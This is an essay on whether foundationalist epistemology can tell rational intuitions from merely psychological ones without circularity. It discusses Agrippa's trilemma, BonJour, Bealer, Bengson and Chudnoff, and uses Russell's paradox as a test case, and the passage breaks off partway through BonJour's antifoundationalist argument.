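# Rational and merely psychological intuitions: can foundationalism tell them apart without circularity?

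## Why foundationalists need some intuitions to count as reasons

Foundationalism is a view in epistemology about justification, which is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold. Foundationalists think that all justified beliefs ultimately rest on basic beliefs, whose justification doesn't depend on inference from other beliefs. The view is old and was close to universal for a long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* lists Aristotle, Descartes, Locke, Leibniz, Berkeley, Hume and Reid among the philosophers who held it or seem to have held it.

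Many foundationalists trace some basic beliefs, above all those of logic, to intuition, a state in which a proposition seems true to someone without conscious inference. But many intuitions are false or come merely from habit. So these foundationalists have to distinguish rational intuitions, which give a reason to believe their content, from merely psychological ones, which don't. Their critics doubt that anyone can make this distinction without already relying on the intuitions they want to justify.

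### The regress of reasons

A woman believes that the refuse truck will come tomorrow, and her neighbour asks why. She answers that tomorrow is Tuesday and the truck comes every Tuesday. He asks why she thinks tomorrow is Tuesday, and she says her phone showed Monday this morning. He asks why she trusts the phone, and she says it has agreed with the newspaper whenever she has looked at both. He can keep asking, because each answer is another belief he can question.

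A series of reasons like hers can go only three ways. It can go on forever, with a new reason at each step. It can go in a circle, as it would if she said that she trusts the newspaper because it agrees with the phone. Or it can stop at a belief for which she gives no reason.

The ancient sceptics used this problem in their arguments. Sextus Empiricus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, probably written in the second or third century CE, describes five "modes", patterns of argument that lead to suspension of judgement. Three of them are the endless regress, the circle and the bare assumption, and the other two appeal to disagreement and to the way appearances vary with the observer. Sextus credits the modes only to "the later Sceptics". Zalabardo (2006) points out in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that a parallel account by Diogenes Laertius, the ancient biographer of philosophers,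 names Agrippa and his school, which is why the problem is often called Agrippa's trilemma.

Aristotle discussed this problem in *Posterior Analytics*, centuries before Agrippa. He describes two parties who agree that all understanding comes from demonstration. One concludes that nobody understands anything, since demonstrations would have to go back without end or start from something undemonstrated. The other concludes that demonstrations can run in a circle. Aristotle argues that they can't, because a demonstration has to start from what is prior to its conclusion and better known, and nothing can be prior to itself. Nor can anybody get through infinitely many steps. He therefore rejects the shared assumption and concludes that some understanding must come without demonstration.

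This is still the standard argument for foundationalism, and it needs a few assumptions. One is that nobody gains justification by inference from an unjustified belief. If a man says that Fred will die soon because Fred has cancer, but the cancer is only a hunch, his listeners will drop the conclusion along with the hunch. Zalabardo sets out the rest. A justified belief needs adequate evidence, which consists of other justified beliefs. A circle of beliefs cannot provide adequate evidence, and human beings have only finitely many beliefs. Together these assumptions imply that no belief is justified. Anyone who wants to escape scepticism must therefore reject one of them, and the main theories of justification reject different ones. Infinitists accept an endless supply of reasons. Coherentists, who think beliefs gain justification by fitting together, allow something like a circle. Reliabilists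 say that the believer needs no evidence for a belief that comes from a mostly accurate process. The foundationalists who appeal to intuition keep the demand for evidence and deny only that evidence must always consist of further beliefs.

### Why the stop must not be arbitrary

For a series of reasons to stop at a basic belief, something must distinguish that belief from a bare assumption. Sextus pointed out that someone who assumes a starting point deserves no more credence than an opponent who assumes its opposite. He added that the lack of proof makes an assumption suspect even if it is true, and that if it is false, the whole argument has a false foundation. And if assuming something were enough to settle it, he argued, we could simply assume the conclusion.

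Klein, in *Infinitism*, gives the worry a modern form with an imaginary "Wednesday Foundationalist", who holds that any belief formed on a Wednesday is basic. Nobody holds this view, and the reason is obvious, since Wednesday's beliefs are no likelier to be true than Friday's. So whatever feature a foundationalist picks out, it has to make the beliefs that have it more likely to be true. BonJour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, spells out the same demand as a short argument that must be available for any basic belief:

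1. The belief has a certain feature.
2. Beliefs with that feature are highly likely to be true.
3. So the belief is highly likely to be true.

A reason to accept the second line is what BonJour calls a meta-justification, a reason to think that beliefs meeting a given standard of justification are likely to be true. He was attacking foundationalism at the time, but only for beliefs about the world of experience. He allowed that a foundation might be unavoidable in logic and mathematics, and he later became one of the best-known defenders of rational insight, his name for rational intuition.

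Klein thinks that the demand is fatal. If the foundationalist says that this feature does make the belief likelier to be true, she has given a reason for the supposedly basic belief, and the regress starts again. In *Arbitrary Foundations?*, Engelsma answers by asking what "arbitrary" means here. On Klein's usage, a belief escapes arbitrariness if there is a reason that really does make it probable and that the believer could, in suitable circumstances, endorse as her own. (Both conditions matter. Someone can always cite a "reason" for thinking that fish wear army boots, for instance that everything with fins wears them.) Engelsma argues that a foundationalist is free to require such reasons of basic beliefs too. This seems right, but a basic belief by definition doesn't get its justification from another belief. The reason must therefore be something else, such as an experience or an intuition,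 and it must be a good reason, not just something that prompts the belief.

### What the senses leave out

Sense experience and awareness of one's own mind are the obvious places to look for what justifies basic beliefs. The Stanford entry on foundationalism cites James Pryor's examples of beliefs that seem to need no support from other beliefs: that one feels tired, that one has a headache, that one intends to get a glass of water, and that black is not white. A person can feel a headache, but no amount of inspecting black things and white things seems to be what makes it reasonable to believe that black is not white.

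It seems that nobody can draw a conclusion without beliefs of this odd kind. Suppose a palm reader says that Fred will die soon because the "lifeline" on his hand is short. The line may well be short, but the palm reader has no reason to think that lines on a hand have to do with length of life. Philosophers disagree about whether a person must have a justified belief in the connection between evidence and conclusion or whether some looser grasp is enough, but there must be a connection. In most reasoning, logic supplies it. In *On Our Knowledge of General Principles*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell imagines two men working out the date. If yesterday was the 15th, today is the 16th, and a diary confirms that yesterday was the 15th, so they conclude that today is the 16th. This step depends on the principle that whatever follows from a true proposition is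 true. A man who doubted the principle could not be argued into it, since every argument would use it.

Rationalists, who think that reason by itself can justify some beliefs, deny that we could learn from experience that two and two are four, for two reasons. First, as Leibniz observes in *New Essays*, the senses give only instances, and no number of instances can show that a truth is necessary. Second, experience seems to bear differently on arithmetic than on beliefs such as that all men are mortal. People believe that all men are mortal because they know of very many deaths and no exceptions, and a single death would not persuade them. Russell remarks that once a person has understood "two and two are four" through one instance, further instances add no confidence. Readers of *Gulliver's Travels* can also imagine the Struldbrugs, who never die, but not a world in which two and two make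 five. Even when people learn that two litres of water and two of alcohol yield noticeably less than four litres of liquid, they revise a belief about liquids and keep their arithmetic.

Philosophers call a justification a priori when it does not depend on sense experience, though experience may still play a role in learning the concepts. A child may need to handle apples or coins to understand what "two" means, but on the rationalist's account these objects are not her evidence for truths about numbers.

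Casullo (2000), in *The Coherence of Empiricism*, gives an empiricist reply that is good as far as it goes. It addresses BonJour's later version of the generality argument, on which experience can't justify a general principle directly because it concerns particular objects at particular times and places. Rationalists say that intuition does better because thought can take in properties themselves, such as redness and not just this red cup. Casullo objects that they have never explained how a thought does this, except by metaphors of sight and grasping. BonJour's own attempt accounts at most for thoughts about particular things that have the property. If such thoughts can justify a general principle, it is unclear why experiences of particular things can't. So the limits of the senses give a motive for appealing to intuition, but they don't show that intuition can do what the senses can't.

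### The laws of identity and non-contradiction

Two principles are often proposed as basic beliefs. The law of identity is that everything is itself (for any x, x = x). The law of non-contradiction, in Aristotle's classic statement in the *Metaphysics*, is that no attribute can both belong and not belong to the same subject at the same time and in the same respect. The qualifications deal with apparent exceptions. A door can be open in the morning and shut at noon. A pea between crossed fingers feels like two objects and looks like one, but Aristotle says these conflicting appearances belong to different senses.

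The two laws are appealing stopping points because they hold of everything, so no special science has the job of establishing them. They are also so simple that there is nothing more obvious to derive them from. Aristotle says that people who ask for a proof of non-contradiction show a lack of education, because proving everything would mean an infinite regress, and if some things need no proof, these people could not name a better candidate. Russell is less impressed by the two laws' special status. Tradition groups them with the law of excluded middle ("Everything must either be or not be") as the three "laws of thought", but he thinks it does so "for no very good reason", since other logical principles are just as evident.

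Russell also thinks the label "laws of thought" is misleading, for a reason central to the dispute. Aristotle argued that nobody can actually believe a contradiction, even if they say they do. If he was right, that would be a fact about human minds, and a sceptic could accept it and still ask whether the world conforms to the law of non-contradiction. Russell says the important fact is that things behave in accordance with the laws, so people who think in accordance with them think truly.

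### Causes and reasons

Compare four things that can strike a person as true without any conscious reasoning.

A gambler has watched the roulette ball land on black six times in a row and feels certain that red is next. On a fair European wheel, 18 of the 37 pockets are red, so the chance of red is a little under 49 per cent, as it was before the run began. People's tendency to expect short runs to even out explains his certainty, which would have been just as strong whatever the ball was about to do.

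An experienced nurse on a neonatal ward looks at a baby and judges at once that it has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She may be unable to say what she noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) mentions research on such judgements among nurses, firefighters and chess players, but distinguishes them from the intuitions that matter in philosophy; some theorists would rather call them trained perception. These judgements may feel much like the gambler's certainty, but they have a different source. Infection changes how a baby looks, and the nurse has learned to detect the change over years on the ward, where later tests showed which babies were ill. Anyone who doubts her can check how often she is right.

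Some principles seem obvious but are false. It seems undeniable that removing one bean from a heap leaves a heap, and that a cone of a thousand beans is a heap. But applying the first claim a thousand times implies that no beans at all make a heap, so at least one of the two claims is not true. In a clearer case from set theory, it seems obvious that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. But the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. This is a contradiction, so there is no such set and the principle is false. Yet the principle still seems true after one has followed the refutation, just as the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after one has measured them.

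The last example is the law of non-contradiction. It also seems obvious, immediately and in full generality, and this feeling may be hard to tell from the one that accompanies the false principle about sets. But the refutation of that principle depended on the law, since without it the contradiction would have been no reason to give anything up.

A merely psychological intuition, like the gambler's, has a cause unconnected to the truth of what seems so, and therefore gives no reason to believe it. The defect is not simply having a cause, since every state of mind presumably has causes, including the nurse's judgement and anyone's conviction that nothing is both so and not so. A merely psychological intuition can also turn out to be true. Red may come up, and the gambler still had no reason to expect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* suggests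 that Kant may have been justified a priori in believing that every event has a cause, although many physicists now think that some subatomic events happen at random. If that is right, a rational intuition can be false, and the false principle about sets may have been reasonable to believe until someone found the contradiction.

We can check the gambler's intuitions against the wheel and the nurse's against blood tests, but we can't check the law of non-contradiction in this way. We can't ask whether it would still have seemed true had it been false, because nobody can describe a situation in which it is false. Nor can we count how often the intuition succeeds, because any count assumes that a success is not also a failure. So a foundationalist who wants to stop the regress of reasons at this law needs a different kind of answer. They must give a principle that explains why the seeming truth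 of non-contradiction counts as a reason to believe it when the gambler's certainty about red does not, and say what justifies that principle.

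## Proposed marks of a rational intuition

Anyone who wants to separate rational intuitions from merely psychological ones should first say what an intuition is. Philosophers disagree about this, which matters to foundationalists because they want an intuition to be a reason for a belief. If having the intuition that everything is identical to itself is just believing it, the intuition can't support that belief.

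### Beliefs, inclinations and seemings

David Lewis held the simplest view, writing in 1983 that our intuitions "are simply opinions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intuition). On this view, to have an intuition that something is true is just to believe it. This has the advantage of requiring no special state of mind. But people believe many things without having any intuition about them, for instance that they are hungry. They also have intuitions that they don't believe, such as the principle that for every condition there is a set of the things that meet it, which still seems true after its refutation.

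A natural repair is to count as intuitions only beliefs that the person didn't consciously infer from other beliefs. This still includes the belief that one is hungry and most beliefs based on perception or memory. Kirk Ludwig is stricter and counts only beliefs formed solely through competence with the concepts involved. That excludes beliefs about hunger and beliefs based on sight, but it may also imply that intuitions are never false. It also makes it hard for people to know whether they are having an intuition, since they can't observe the unconscious causes of their beliefs.

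Peter van Inwagen suggested that some intuitions are tendencies that make a belief attractive without bringing us all the way to accepting it. On the corresponding definition, a person has the intuition that p if and only if they are disposed to believe that p. The definition allows people to have intuitions they don't believe, but it includes too much. A man with a dog behind him is disposed to believe that there is a dog nearby, since he would believe it if he turned round. *The Intellectual Given* (Bengson 2015) describes a Dr Jones who has just read decisive evidence against his theory of why the Rocky Mountain locust disappeared. The theory no longer strikes Jones as true, but he still feels inclined to believe it because, without realising it, he badly wants it to be right.

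Bengson thinks the opposite can happen too. A philosopher may be convinced that everything is physical, in a sense that rules out "zombies", beings physically just like us but without consciousness. It may still strike her that there could be zombies, but she trusts her theory so much, and such intuitions so little, that she feels no temptation to believe it.

Timothy Williamson doubts that there is any such state. When he considers the principle about sets, he finds only a conscious inclination to believe it, which he resists because he knows better. Chudnoff (2011), in *What Intuitions Are Like*, replies on behalf of people who say that they have the intuition but no inclination. If the inclination Williamson attributes to them is unconscious, it can't be the intuition, which is conscious. If it is conscious, he has to explain why they don't notice it. Chudnoff knows what it is like to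 be inclined both ways about whether the US Senate will pass a decent health care bill, and he finds nothing similar when he considers principles about sets that he knows to be false. This reply is fair, but each side relies on its own introspection, and it is hard to see what would settle the matter.

Ernest Sosa also treats an intuition as a disposition to believe, but he restricts its source. On his definition, a person has the intuition that p if and only if they are disposed to believe p merely on the basis of understanding it. This excludes the man with the dog, and it excludes Jones because his inclination comes from a wish. George Bealer objected that a woman driving home in heavy traffic may have many such dispositions while having no intuitions at that moment. Sosa later appealed to a felt attraction to assent, which would answer this objection. Bengson still objects that an attraction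 is a pull towards doing something, namely assenting, and that feeling a pull doesn't by itself make it seem reasonable to give in.

Bealer holds that an intuition is a seeming, a conscious state distinct from belief. Bealer (1999), in *A Theory of the A Priori*, gives the example of first meeting one of de Morgan's laws, such as that if A and B are not both true, then at least one of them is false. At first it may seem neither true nor false, and after a moment's reflection it seems true. This seeming is intellectual, unlike the way a stick in water seems bent. Belief can occur without a seeming, as when Bealer believes theorems because he has seen proofs of them, although they don't seem true to him. He also thinks that seemings are harder to manipulate than beliefs, because invoking a false authority can briefly make a person believe almost anything but can't so easily make it seem true.

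Bengson accepts most of this but objects that Bealer leaves "seeming" unexplained. The word has several uses, and someone who says "it seems to be a theorem" after working through a long proof may be reporting only an inclination to believe it. Bengson explains intuition by comparing it with perception. A hope has a content but doesn't represent the world as being that way, whereas a belief does. A perceptual experience also presents things as being so, and according to Bengson an intuition does the same. A schoolboy who has memorised that the square root of 2209 is 47 believes it, but nothing presents it to him as true. When Ramanujan saw at once that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways, by contrast, this was presented to him as true. Presentations in this sense are conscious and involuntary, and can be clear or hazy. They incline a person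 to believe their content and make it seem fitting to do so.

Chudnoff's version is more demanding. He thinks that when you intuit that p, it seems to you that p, and you also seem to be aware of something that makes p true, or at least makes true a closely connected proposition that strikes you in the same experience. When you see that your car is red, for example, you seem to see the redness that makes this true. When you see that it is moving at 60 miles per hour, you see a speedometer, which only indicates the speed. When someone works out that every diameter of a circle is a line of symmetry by imagining circles folded along their diameters, the intuition is like seeing the redness, because they seem to be aware of the nature of circles.

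This is plausible for geometry, but less so for the beliefs that interest foundationalists most. Bengson later objects in *Intuition in Philosophical Inquiry* that people who find the law of non-contradiction obvious commonly have no idea what, if anything, makes it true. Chudnoff can reply that their awareness is obscure, or that they are aware of what makes a related proposition true. His example is the intuition that nothing is distinct from itself, which may depend on an awareness of what makes it true that everything is identical to itself. But if the awareness can be so faint or indirect, it would be hard to tell whether it is present.

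Bealer, Chudnoff and Bengson all accept that an intuition can be false. Their definitions distinguish intuitions from hopes, guesses and remembered facts, but we need a further mark to decide which intuitions to trust. The best way to test a proposed mark is to check how it classifies an intuition that misled some very good logicians.

### A false principle that seems necessary

Naive comprehension is the principle that for every condition, there is a set containing all and only the things that meet it. The condition of being a prime number below ten gives the set of 2, 3, 5 and 7, and being a unicorn gives the set with no members. It is hard to see how a condition could fail to have a set, since there seems to be nothing to a set beyond its members, and the condition settles what they are.

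Some sets, if the principle is true, are members of themselves. The set of teaspoons is not a teaspoon, so it is not one of its own members. But the set of things that are not teaspoons is itself not a teaspoon, and so it is one of its own members. Not being a member of itself is therefore a condition that the set of teaspoons meets and the set of non-teaspoons doesn't. Bertrand Russell applied the principle to this condition in 1901:

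1. For every condition, there is a set containing all and only the things that meet it.
2. So there is a set, R, containing all and only the things that are not members of themselves.
3. So for anything at all, it is a member of R if and only if it is not a member of itself.
4. So R is a member of R if and only if R is not a member of R.

The last line is a contradiction. If R is a member of itself, it fails the condition and so is not a member. If it is not a member of itself, it meets the condition and so is a member. The argument uses the principle, one condition and a little logic, but no facts about the physical world. Anyone who keeps the logic has to give up the principle.

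Set theorists replaced the old principle with a weaker one. Under the axioms that Ernst Zermelo published in 1908, a condition only picks out a set from the members of a set we already have. Let A be any set, and let R now be the set of members of A that are not members of themselves. Then R is a member of itself if and only if it is a member of A *and* is not a member of itself. This leads to a contradiction if R is a member of A, so R is not a member of A. Every set therefore leaves something out, and the reasoning that refuted the old principle now proves that there is no set of everything.

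Other false principles about sets are just as tempting. Chudnoff reports that it still seems to him that there is a set of all the ordinals, the numbers that continue the series first, second, third and so on into the infinite. He knows that there isn't, because such a set would determine an ordinal greater than every ordinal in it.

The error had serious consequences for Gottlob Frege, who had spent years trying to derive arithmetic from logic alone. One of his axioms implied, roughly, that two conditions determine the same collection exactly when the same things meet both. Russell's contradiction follows from this axiom, even though it looks harmless. Russell wrote to Frege about it in 1902, when the second volume of Frege's work was in press, and Frege added an appendix in response.

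### Clarity and self-evidence

Descartes thought that whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly was true. He called a perception clear when it is present and open to an attentive mind, and distinct when it is also so sharply separated from everything else that it contains only what is clear. He appealed to God to guarantee the rule, and critics have complained ever since that his argument for God relies on it. A person can notice clarity in this sense, but Bengson points out that a false principle can be clearly and vividly presented even to someone who has no confidence in it because they know the refutation. Naive comprehension, for example, looks just as clear after one learns about Russell's paradox.

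A follower of Descartes could say that the intuition was clear but never distinct, because people confused two ideas, a collection gathered from things that are already there and the range of everything that meets some condition. This may well be the right diagnosis, but the contradiction prompted it. Before 1901, the confusion didn't feel like confusion, and few of those who found the principle obvious had any reason to suspect it.

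Frege's case gives some support to felt evidence as a mark. Buckner, in *Frege on self-evidence, etc*, quotes him as saying in the appendix that he had never disguised from himself the axiom's "lack of the self-evidence that belongs to the other axioms". This could be hindsight, but Frege added that he had already pointed out the weakness in the preface to his first volume, published in 1893. So he seems to have felt a difference, and he was right about which axiom was weakest. But he felt only that the axiom was less evident than the others, and he still thought it good enough to support the whole of arithmetic. Requiring the highest degree of evidence would have excluded the axiom for Frege, but it would not exclude naive comprehension for someone who finds it as obvious as anything in logic.

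Robert Audi defines self-evidence in terms of understanding rather than feeling. On his account, a self-evident proposition is a truth such that anyone who adequately understands it is thereby justified in believing it, and anyone who believes it on the basis of that understanding knows it. A self-evident truth need not be obvious. Audi's example is that there can't be great-grandchildren without at least four generations of people, which some readers have to think about for a moment. Someone may also understand a self-evident truth without believing it.

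Naive comprehension isn't self-evident in Audi's sense, because it isn't true. But this doesn't help someone deciding whether to believe the principle, since they would have to know whether it is true before they could tell whether it is self-evident. They could ask instead whether they understand it adequately and whether this understanding inclines them to believe it, but a logician in 1895 would have answered yes to both questions.

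### Seeming necessary

Bealer's mark is more substantial. He counts an intuition as rational only if its content seems necessary. It seems true without inference that a house will fall if someone undermines it, but this doesn't seem necessary, since we can easily suppose that the house stays where it is or even rises into the air. It also seems true without inference that if P, then not not P, and this does seem as if it could not be otherwise.

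We could define a rational intuition as an intellectual seeming that p is *necessarily* true. But a child may find it obvious that two and two are four without having a concept of necessity. Joel Pust therefore also counts cases in which p seems true and would seem necessary if the person considered whether it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that people might then be unable to tell directly whether their intuition is rational, since this would depend on how they would respond to that question as well as on what they are now conscious of. This seems a minor problem, because they can ask themselves whether p is necessary.

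Requiring that an intuition seem necessary does exclude the gambler's feeling that red is next, since however certain he is, he can imagine the ball landing on black again. It also excludes an experienced nurse's judgement that a baby has sepsis, though that judgement is a good reason to call a doctor, and the intuition that a house will fall if it is undermined, though that is true. The mark therefore distinguishes intuitions by the sort of claim they are about, not by how much support they give. Bealer wouldn't deny this, since he is trying to identify the evidence used in logic, mathematics and philosophy.

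False claims within those subjects can seem necessary too. In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two and shows that the prize is not there. The contestant's door still has a one in three chance of hiding the prize, and the other closed door has a two in three chance, because the contestant's first choice is wrong two times out of three, and whenever it is wrong the prize is behind the other closed door. Yet most people think the two doors are now equally likely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on a priori justification notes that the chances still seem equal to some people who know the answer. The right answer is necessary, since it follows from the rules by arithmetic, but the wrong one seems necessary too, because people can't see how the chance could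 be anything other than a half with two doors left and one prize.

Naive comprehension passes even more easily. If it seems true to someone at all, it also seems necessary, so the mark does not exclude it.

### Seeing why

BonJour thinks that in a rational insight a person sees why a proposition has to be true, which is more than its seeming true or even necessary. His favourite example, from *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998) and discussed in Morlock's *The Rationalist's Dilemma* (2006), is that no object can be wholly red and wholly green at once. BonJour says that someone who understands this claim can grasp that the natures of redness and greenness keep any surface from having both. In a passage reproduced on Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour* page, he denies that insights are "brute convictions of truth" like hunches that a person finds compelling, because they purport to show,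 at some level, why the claim must be true.

Audi thinks this requirement is too strong, and that a person can be justified a priori by seeing that a proposition is true without seeing that it is necessary. Baehr (2003), in *Necessity and Rational Insight*, sides with BonJour, arguing that the cases that seem to favour Audi do not. The dispute makes no difference to naive comprehension, which seems both true and necessary. The important question there is whether people also seem to see why it is true.

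BonJour's requirement helps with the gambler. If someone asks him why red must come next, he may say that the colours have to even out, but nothing about the ball or the wheel connects the last six spins with the next one. The apparent connection disappears when he tries to spell it out. The requirement also fits one difference between seeing that red excludes green and merely being unable to picture a surface with both colours, which might only be a limit of our imagination.

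But people who find naive comprehension obvious can give quite a good reason for it. A condition divides everything into what meets it and what doesn't, and a set is nothing over and above its members. So once the condition has settled which things are members, nothing more is needed for the set to exist. This explains the principle by the nature of sets and conditions, as BonJour wants. Only the case of R shows that something is wrong with the explanation. It assumes that the condition can divide up everything before the set exists, although the set would have to be one of the things divided.

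Defenders of BonJour might say that this was never an insight, because nobody can see why something is so if it isn't so. That is true, but it makes "insight" like Audi's "self-evident", a word that applies only when the person is right. It would help to know what happens in a real insight that doesn't happen in a false one. Morlock reports Paul Boghossian's objection that nobody has explained clearly what an act of rational insight consists in, or how it could reveal the natures of properties. BonJour replies that nobody has explained consciousness either, and we don't conclude that it doesn't exist. Morlock finds some force in this, though BonJour himself concedes that the existence of rational insights is less obvious than the existence of consciousness. Even if the lack of an explanation is no reason to deny that insights exist, it still matters for telling real insights from false ones,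 because without an account of how insight works we can't point to the step that went wrong when people thought about sets.

### Apparent insight and the two premises

BonJour concedes that people can be wrong about whether they have had an insight, and may be unable to tell at the time. He therefore distinguishes rational insight, in which a person grasps a necessary truth, from *apparent* rational insight, in which they seem to themselves to do so but may be mistaken. He thinks the apparent insight is what justifies the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he wants to allow that a priori justification can be fallible and that people can lose it.

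There is a good case for this concession. Suppose that in 1895 one logician is thinking about the law of non-contradiction and another about naive comprehension. Each considers her claim carefully and seems to see that it must be true, and why. If only real insight justified a belief, the first would be reasonable and the second unreasonable, although the second had made no mistake she could have noticed. It is more natural to say that both were justified, and that Russell's argument later gave the second logician a defeater, which is information that removes an existing justification. Naive comprehension may still seem true to her, but she is no longer reasonable in believing it.

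BonJour needs a mark that makes truth likely, though not one that excludes every false principle. By his own 1978 standard, a believer needs two premises, that her belief has the feature and that beliefs with the feature are highly likely to be true. If the feature is being the content of an apparent insight, she can confirm the first premise by reflecting on her own state of mind. But the second is a substantial claim, and she can't take it for granted, since some apparent insights are false. If the feature is being the content of a real insight, the second premise is trivially true, since nobody has a real insight into a falsehood. But she can't confirm the first premise by inspecting her state of mind, because a false apparent insight might look just the same to her.

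Each of the other marks also either belongs to some mistaken intuitions or can't be identified by reflection. People can tell by introspection when a proposition feels clear or appears necessary, but mistaken intuitions can have these features too. Audi's self-evidence guarantees truth, but a person can't establish by introspection that a proposition is self-evident. Sosa's mark is a disposition to believe on the basis of understanding alone, and its problem depends on how much understanding it requires. If a partial grasp of "set" and "condition" is enough, the mark includes naive comprehension, which is false. If the understanding has to be so complete that it never leads to error, nobody can tell by reflection that they have it.

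Bengson's account does not seem to avoid the choice. He lists good conditions for intuition, which include mastery of the relevant concepts, attention to distinctions, calm and open-minded reflection, and a guard against bias. When all of them are met, he thinks, the fact itself is part of the intuition, which is therefore true. People can check some of the conditions, and knowing about the others can help them find mistakes, so following this advice would improve most people's intuitions. But Frege was careful and understood his concepts as well as anyone of his time. Checking the conditions he could check would not have stopped him from accepting his false axiom. If he failed to meet one he could not check, the evidence for that failure is that the axiom was false.

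Another way to exclude naive comprehension is to trust only intuitions about particular cases. Bealer says that our elementary intuitions about concrete cases are reliable on balance, and he traces their reliability to what it takes to understand a concept. Naive comprehension is a claim about all conditions, so this rule would count against it. But the laws of identity and non-contradiction are also claims about everything, so a foundationalist who adopted the rule would have to find some other support for them.

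John Hawthorne raises a related question about the feel of an intuition, which he calls "Glow". He asks whether a seeming would be evidence if the person were aware of its Glow but the Glow was unreliable. He suspects that rationalists can't answer such questions well unless they give up the idea that only what is accessible from the inside matters to justification. Those who keep that idea have to argue that apparent insights are mostly true. Naive comprehension doesn't show that they aren't, since it is one failure and there may be a great many successes. But counting the successes in logic and set theory requires deciding which apparent insights are true, and it is hard to see how anyone could do this without relying on other apparent insights.

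## The argument that any such mark is chosen in a circle

Whatever mark foundationalists choose, they need some reason to think that intuitions with that mark are mostly true, and a critic can argue in four steps that they will never get one without going in a circle:

1. Some intuitions give no justification for believing their content.
2. So a foundationalist who relies on intuitions needs a principle of the form "intuitions with mark M give justification".
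3. The foundationalist needs a justification for this principle, because without one the choice of M is arbitrary.
4. The justification can come only from an intuition or from other evidence. If it comes from an intuition, it is circular. If it comes from other evidence, the supposedly basic beliefs depend on something further, and anyone reasoning from that evidence has to use the logic in question.

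The conclusion is that any justification of a principle for picking out rational intuitions is circular, at least if the principle has to cover the laws of logic.

The gambler's hunch that red is next is enough to support premise 1. Naive comprehension is a harder case, since logicians before 1901 may have been reasonable to believe it. Rationalists don't usually dispute the premise. BonJour (1997), in *Epistemological objections to rationalism*, grants that an apparent insight may be so compelling that a person can't escape it, and that this doesn't show they have a reason to think it true.

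To illustrate premise 4 with Bealer's mark, suppose a philosopher defends the principle that intuitions give justification when their content seems necessary. When asked why, she says that on reflection the principle just seems right. If it also seems necessary to her, she is trusting the principle because it passes its own test. If it doesn't seem necessary, then by her own standard her intuition gives her no justification. She could propose a different mark for intuitions about justification, but then she would need a principle about that mark too.

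A principle gains little support from passing its own test, because an arbitrary principle can pass too. For example, a man might trust only the intuitions he has before breakfast, and this policy would pass its own test if he had arrived at it by intuition before breakfast.

Suppose instead that the philosopher goes through a hundred old intuitions that seemed necessary and finds that 95 of them were true. If this record is what makes it reasonable for her to believe the law of non-contradiction, then her belief in the law isn't basic. She also relied on the law in compiling the record, as anyone counting successes must. Checking intuitions against the senses or experiments may help with other subjects, but it still relies on logic.

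### Descartes, Reid and the problem of the criterion

Descartes's defence of his rule that clear and distinct perceptions are true is a famous example of such a circle. He argued in the *Meditations* (1641) that he had an idea of a perfect being, that only a perfect being could have caused it, and that such a being would not deceive him about what he perceived clearly and distinctly. But he accepted the steps of this argument because he perceived them clearly and distinctly. The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that Descartes could not be sure that God exists until he was sure that clear and distinct perceptions are true.

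Descartes replied that he didn't need God's guarantee for what he was perceiving clearly at that moment, only for conclusions he remembered having perceived clearly. This breaks the circle, but only by accepting present clear perceptions without any guarantee. A logician attending closely to naive comprehension in 1895 could have made the same claim for it, though it was later shown to be inconsistent.

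The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to use reason to show that reason is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports that he compared this to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. An honest man and a liar would both say yes, so the answer is no evidence either way. *Against epistemic circularity* (Bondy, 2011) retells Michael Bergmann's courtroom version, in which a juror doubts a witness called Hank. Another juror mentions having overheard Hank say that he is trustworthy, and the first juror declares that this settles it.

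Reid also asked why anybody should trust reason more than the senses. Sceptics often demand that reason approve the senses before we believe them, and Reid replied that the two "came both out of the same shop". Alvin Plantinga quotes this reply in *BonJourian Coherentism*, a chapter published online by Gifford Archives, but thinks Reid may have been a bit hasty. Sceptics usually start from the fact that the senses sometimes mislead us, as when thirsty travellers see an oasis and find only sand. Plantinga points out that the travellers know they were misled because they went and looked, and because they remember what they saw before.

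Premise 1 raises a similar problem. We know that the gambler's hunch is worthless because we can count the pockets on the wheel and work out the chances. If rationalists are right that this arithmetic depends on intuition, a critic who uses the gambler's case already trusts some intuitions. The critic can still borrow the foundationalist's own beliefs and argue that they lead to trouble. But a critic who refused to trust any intuition would have no grounds for premise 1, or for the inference from the four premises to the conclusion.

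The ancient sceptics posed the general problem. People disagree about almost everything, so we need a criterion to tell true beliefs from false ones. But people disagree about the criterion as well, and to settle that dispute we would need to know already which beliefs are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates this "problem of the criterion" as a clash between two claims about sources of belief:

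- We can't know that a belief from some source is true unless we first know that the source is reliable.
- We can't know that a source is reliable unless we first know that some beliefs from it are true.

Testing one source against another, for example memory against sight, would not avoid the circle. We would first have to know that sight is reliable, and since we have only a few sources, we would soon come back to one we had already used.

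Roderick Chisholm distinguished three responses to the problem in his 1973 lecture *The Problem of the Criterion*. "Methodists" start with a general test and use it to decide what we know. His examples were empiricists such as Locke and Hume, who required respectable beliefs to come from sense experience in the right way. "Particularists" start with clear instances of knowledge and work out the tests from them. Sceptics say that we can't do either until we have done the other, so we can do neither. Chisholm was a particularist, because he thought it arbitrary to begin with a sweeping generalisation and absurd to keep it when it implied that we don't know the most obvious things. He admitted that his approach begged the question, but he thought that every other response did too.

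### BonJour's argument against basic beliefs

In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), BonJour turned his demand for a meta-justification into an argument against all empirical foundations. Howard-Snyder (1998), in *BonJour's 'Basic Antifoundationalist Argument' and the Doctrine of the Given*, sets out its steps, which come to this:

- (a) Suppose that some beliefs about the world of experience are basic.
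- (b) No belief is justified unless there is something that makes its truth likely.
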